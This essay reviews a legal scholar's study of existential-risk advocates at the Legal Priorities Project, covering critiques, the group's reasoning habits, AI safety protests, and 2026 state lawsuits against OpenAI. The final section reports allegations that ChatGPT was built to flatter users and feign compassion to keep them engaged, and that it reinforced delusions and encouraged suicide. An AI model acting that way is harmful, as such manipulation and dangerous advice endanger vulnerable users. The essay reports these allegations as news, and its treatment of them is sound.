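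### The people who are alive now

Critics object, more basically, that this work draws attention and money away from people who are suffering today. Bliss cites the philosopher Émile Torres, who argued in 2021 that comparing existing disasters with the loss of a vast future makes them look trivial. Another philosopher, Kieran Setiya, questioned the assumption that it matters morally whether more happy people come into existence. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who have worked on existential risk, objected to a small, unrepresentative group shaping decisions about dangers that face everyone. Bliss's interviewees said that some diplomats from the Global South thought the proposals diverted attention from their own people's problems and distrusted the rich countries where the ideas began.

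The advocates reply that a catastrophe would also kill people who are alive now, and that the poor would probably suffer most because, as an internal LPP report pointed out, people with resources can avoid some of these harms. This is a good answer to the objection that the work benefits only imaginary people, but it does not show that the work does more for the poor than spending the same money on malaria would. The critics' case about money was weaker than it sounded, though, because global health and poverty still received the largest share of effective altruist funding in the 2021 figures Bliss cites.

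Their other reply is that democracy is unfair to future people, since it counts only the preferences of those now alive. That is true, but it doesn't follow that these particular lawyers should correct for it. One participant went further and said that following the values of "present humans" might be "almost irresponsible", because people are biased against thinking about unlikely disasters and distant generations. People do have such biases, but if the advocates attribute every disagreement to bias, living people can't correct them any more than future people can. Most of those Bliss met did not go that far, and wanted to be accountable to the living as well.

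Bliss concedes much of what critics say about the community's makeup. He describes it as disproportionately white, male and elite-educated, and tilted toward the Global North, and he accepts that it may appreciate present suffering less as a result. In the 2020 survey of effective altruists he cites, 70.5 percent of respondents were male and 75.9 percent identified only as white. LPP was more international than most organisations in the field, but an elite law school can bring together people from many countries with largely similar backgrounds.

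LPP also supported new groups in the Global South. A Kenyan member ran an eleven-week fellowship in Nairobi for about 60 law students. Some of them initially found longtermism "almost ridiculous" in a country with so much poverty, hunger and corruption, but he told Bliss that their "minds were changed drastically". When he surveyed the fellows at the end, they rated people in the far future as the cause deserving most concern.

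The survey is weak evidence of that change. The course's teacher also ran the survey, and students know what their teacher hopes to hear, especially when he may be able to help them find work in the field. Bliss gives no response rate and no comparison with similar students who did not attend, and there is no later survey to show whether the new opinions lasted. The fact that several fellows went on to jobs concerned with existential risk is somewhat better evidence.

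Even a perfect survey would have shown only that LPP could persuade Kenyan law students. If including more people is supposed to make the advocates accountable, the students also need to be able to persuade LPP, and Bliss reports no change that LPP made because of what they said.

### Scientist or advocate?

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, complained that lawyers were badly equipped to deal with catastrophic risk. He argued that they assume whatever version of the truth suits their client and try to persuade others of it, while scientists try to find out which version is right. He wanted law schools to recruit more students with scientific training and teach basic science to the rest, so that lawyers could reason about probabilities and would take a small chance of an enormous disaster seriously. Bliss thinks the existential advocates are the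 lawyers Posner hoped for, although they generally lack the scientific training and learned to think this way from effective altruism instead.

People ordinarily expect a lawyer to argue for the client's side and set aside her own opinion of whether the client deserves to win. This makes sense in a courtroom, where the opponent also has a lawyer and a judge hears both. In a meeting with a legislator, there may be nobody to give the other side, so this approach makes less sense and an adviser has more reason to volunteer the weaknesses in her own case.

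Lawyers have the most room for Posner's kind of reasoning before they take a client. In *Representing Climate Wreckers*, the law professor Camila Bustos discusses fossil fuel companies that spread disinformation. She points out that American lawyers have no duty to represent any given client, and argues that they should therefore answer for the clients they choose. The same freedom lets existential advocates pick cases by expected impact, and by her argument they should have to defend their choices too.

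Once a lawyer has taken a case, the roles of scientist and lawyer can conflict. A scientist who learns that an experiment matters less than she thought should drop it and start a better one. But if the cleaner's lawyer learns halfway through that her case will do almost nothing to prevent pandemics, he still owes her the same effort. He can still think like a scientist about her chances of winning, because that helps her. The two roles can fit into one career, and a good lawyer may well need both, but while he represents her he cannot let his estimate of what is best for humanity decide how he handles her case.

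## Can a small expert group become a broad movement?

Bliss describes four habits that helped staff at the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) reason the way Posner wanted: admitting uncertainty, preferring deliberation to strong emotion, disagreeing in a friendly way, and keeping group identity weak. Most large movements rely on nearly the opposite habits. That is awkward for the advocates, because scholars of social-change lawyering advise lawyers to work alongside large movements.

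### Four habits

Participants distrusted overconfidence, and one told Bliss that anyone who seemed "overly certain" "will be greeted with suspicion". People who post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, often begin with an "epistemic status", a note on how sure they are and why. But a group that keeps questioning its plans may never finish one, and a participant warned against "changing your trajectory every few weeks".

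The advocates often sounded surer when they spoke to officials. One participant said that policymakers dislike the language of effective altruism, so "you need to speak a different dialect with them". Bliss says that the advocates played down the language of uncertainty, which could mean that they left out jargon or that they left out doubt. Leaving out jargon is fine, but if they left out doubt, legislators would hear a more confident case than the advocates believed and have no way to correct for it.

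The participants were wary of strong emotion because they thought it pulled people towards familiar causes. Some noticed a "missing mood" in themselves, because they worried about billions of future people but felt little. One had worked in animal welfare, where colleagues would "cry together" in meetings. It is harder to cry over people who don't exist yet and can't be met or filmed. Some participants gave money or free legal help to other causes as "outlets for the heart", and one said that their heart was with global poverty and their head with longtermism. But not everyone was so detached. Another participant came to existential risk after psychotherapy that had left them more able to feel compassion for people outside their own circle.

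LPP's weekly meetings opened with "achievements and gratitude", in which staff talked about their health, their pets and the baking shows they liked. Counterarguments came later, and colleagues praised one another for arguing well, whatever the conclusion. Bliss wrote in his notes that they questioned assumptions far more than the academics he knew. Elsewhere in the field, organisers of "red team challenges" gave prizes for the best criticism of views common among effective altruists.

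Bliss also reports evidence against this flattering picture. One participant thought the group could become "too nice", with people keeping quiet because they feared seeming unfriendly. He cites critics, including Cremer and Kemp, who say the community does not welcome some objections, such as doubts about whether AI risk deserves priority. Others have complained of a monoculture. LPP surveyed its staff and wrote a report on "normalizing being more critical toward each other's work". Bliss treats this as a sign of healthy dissent, but it may equally mean that staff thought they criticised one another too little. Watching people argue can't settle the matter, because people with a shared outlook would not raise certain objections at all.

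The last habit was a reluctance to identify with the movement, and even full-time staff hesitated to call themselves effective altruists or longtermists. They feared that strong solidarity would bring pressure to conform and dislike of outsiders. Bliss was surprised by how seldom he heard anyone sneer at people with other priorities. "We unite around our epistemic norms", one participant said, meaning their standards of reasoning. Another remembered that protests for criminal justice reform had given them "certainty and a sense of belonging and having a clear enemy". This participant had found none of that among the existential advocates, but was grateful for their focus on reasoning, which the protests had lacked.

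### The conflict with mobilizing frames

Certainty, belonging and an enemy help a movement grow. Sociologists use the term "mobilizing frames" for ways of presenting an issue that draw many people to a cause. Bliss finds these frames "seemingly point-by-point the exact opposite" of the advocates' habits.

| The advocates' habit | What tends to mobilise large numbers |
|---|---|
| Say how unsure you are | A simple, confident message |
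| Deliberate, and distrust strong emotion | Fear, anger or hope |
| Invite objections from colleagues | A united voice |
| Keep group identity weak | A shared identity and a clear opponent |

The scholarship on integrated advocacy favours a broad base, both for its influence and because supporters can hold the lawyers to account. Building one requires mobilizing frames, but the advocates feared these would weaken the priorities methodology. They expected strong emotion to make the movement drift towards nearer and smaller disasters, which are easier to picture. Some campaigners had already tried frightening people. *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, shows swarms of small drones killing people in great numbers, a disaster that falls far short of extinction.

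Bliss suggests that the advocates could present themselves as a youth movement acting for future generations, with student walkouts and sit-ins like those over climate change. Most of his participants resisted such ideas because they thought a collective identity would make people less willing to dissent.

The argument's last step is weak, because the people who use the frames don't have to be the people who set the priorities. One organisation can hold marches while another drafts laws. Effective altruists already recommend a "portfolio approach", which judges a community by the combined effect of its members' work. The advocates were doing this on a small scale when they used different language with officials than among themselves, apparently without losing the habit of doubt.

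Separate organisations would do more to protect the experts' reasoning than their influence, though, because legislators and journalists do not keep careful track of which group said what. After FTX collapsed, for example, LPP found audiences warier of longtermism in general. A popular campaign can also crowd out an expert one. If thousands of people demand a ban on new data centres, a legislator may vote for the ban and feel that she has dealt with AI.

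Separating the organisations would also do little for accountability, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a broad base. People who march for proposals written by a small institute add pressure but have not chosen the goal, much like the Mississippi parents who accepted Derrick Bell's advice about desegregation. To be accountable to the marchers, the experts would have to let them change the priorities, which the separation was meant to prevent.

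### What Bliss recommends

According to its abstract, Bliss's article "concludes with recommendations for adapting this model" as the community grows and takes on more prominent legal work, but the conclusion offers less than that. Bliss advises the movement to keep diversifying, and in particular to listen to people whose lives already resemble the dystopias that researchers fear. He also suggests that a core of advocates who stay "relatively uncompromising" about the method could be vital to success. He leaves it to further research whether the movement should recruit as widely as possible, try to change public opinion, or stay small and put experts in touch with powerful people.

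Bliss reasonably does not claim to know the answer. But his two pieces of advice can conflict. New members with different experiences may think the method is part of the problem, and he does not explain whose view should prevail if the core disagrees with them.

Bliss has been doing some of the further research himself. Bliss (2024) listed a forthcoming book from Stanford University Press, *Against Extinction: The Rising AI Safety Movement and the Future of Humanity*, on his curriculum vitae of December 2024. By July 2026 he had replaced that entry with *The Maybe?! Movement: AI and the Politics of Deep Uncertainty*, from the same press. It appears to be the same project, though the new title emphasises the advocates' uncertainty instead of the catastrophe they want to prevent. The 2024 curriculum vitae includes reviews of two of his earlier articles but none of "Existential Advocacy", and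 no substantial scholarly response to the paper has come to light.

### Why the choice seemed urgent

Bliss thought the advocates could no longer count on working unnoticed. In August 2022 William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a case for longtermism that became a bestseller and led to a cover story in Time. Three months later FTX collapsed. Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud, and many commentators dismissed existential risk as a billionaire's fantasy or a way to improve his image. OpenAI also released ChatGPT that November, and people who had never read about AI safety could see how fast the technology was advancing.

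A new non-profit, Social Change Lab, studied whether the community should try to build a broader movement. It strongly recommended setting up organisations to hold protests and pressure decision-makers. A small protest movement was already active, and from the spring of 2023 it held more than a dozen demonstrations about AI safety, mostly concerned with existential risk. Bliss could not tell whether the movement would grow, but he was sure the public would now be involved in some way.

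### Protests and coalitions

He was right about public involvement, though protests specifically about existential risk have stayed small. In March 2026, the group Stop the AI Race rallied outside the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from that spring, put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. One sign read "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", and the article also mentions a demand that companies commit to pausing if everyone else does. Both demands were conditional, which suggests that some of the protesters were used to qualifying their claims carefully. A photograph in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) shows another march against AI in San Francisco on July 11, but the caption doesn't give the size of the crowd.

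Far more people dislike AI than protest against it. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which American voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. But in a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. That lends some support to what Bliss's participants feared. There may well be enough people for a mass movement about AI, but most would join for reasons other than existential risk.

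Campaigners disagree about what to do with this. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, wants a coalition built around jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He told Transformer that these are "symptoms" of a problem existential risk advocates also care about: a few very rich people gathering enormous power with no guardrails. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects such a coalition to drop existential risk. He thinks the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whichever organised groups take part will shape the result.

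Leicht's warning is more convincing about what goes into a bill than about public opinion. The public already ranks extinction last, so a coalition has little to lose there. But a few trusted experts can sometimes persuade legislators to include a clause that no voter has asked for, and this might be harder if legislators came to see them as one faction of an angry movement.

At least one campaign has drifted in the opposite direction from the one Bliss's participants feared. Sneha Revanur founded the non-profit Encode to deal with immediate harms, such as those from AI in criminal justice. The host of her interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, describes her as now particularly concerned about existential-scale risks. Encode helped to pass AI safety laws in California and New York and to make sharing deepfake pornography a crime. One founder's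 change of mind proves little about movements in general, but Encode has worked on near and distant dangers together, which the argument from drift would not lead one to expect.

Anger also carries a risk of violence. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat server of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer points out that if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalised people, decades of climate activism should have produced more violence than they did, and argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. That may be true, but careful organisations still worry about being associated with heated language. The Center for AI Safety, a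 non-profit, parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him, because clips had surfaced of him calling burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the race. He later said he regretted the wording.

Others are trying to recruit particular groups before the general public. In *What lawyers can do for AI safety*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a barrister with more than ten years in litigation and human rights writes that the legal profession "needs to be stirred into action". *Help me launch Obsolete*, a post promoting a book meant to build a new movement, offers discounts to reading groups and asks for introductions to podcast hosts, organisers and members of Congress. Practising lawyers would be useful recruits because they know about clients and courtrooms, with which LPP had less experience, but they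 would also bring the habits of advocacy that Posner complained about.

### The states sue OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts, without waiting for a broad movement. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists the states as Arizona, Arkansas, Montana, Idaho, West Virginia, Nebraska, Kansas and Iowa. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to the technology newsletter Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June.

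The states are suing under consumer protection law. They allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and designed it to be agreeable and imitate compassion so that people would trust it and keep using it. The harms they allege include reinforced delusions, dangerous medical advice, encouragement of suicide and help with planning mass shootings. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to its parental controls and other protections for young users.

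These harms are much nearer and smaller than extinction, but the suits don't confirm the fear of drift. Drift would mean that people who set out to prevent extinction ended up working on something else, and there is no sign that these attorneys general ever set out to prevent it. The suits are better evidence of which harms reach a courtroom. An attorney general enforcing a consumer law can point to a product, a promise and a customer. She doesn't need a willing plaintiff like the cleaner in the laboratory case, who could end the case by settling. The attorney general is elected in all eight states, so she also answers to living voters, who rank extinction low among their concerns.

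According to Xinhua, some of the states also want limits on building AI models that improve themselves, unless someone can show that those models are aligned with human values. An existential advocate could have made the same demand. If the report is right, lawyers have attached a remedy for a very large risk to a case about much smaller ones. The remedy may not make it into a final judgment or settlement, because a judge could struggle to connect self-improving models with misleading claims about a chatbot, and a state that wanted to settle quickly could drop this demand first.
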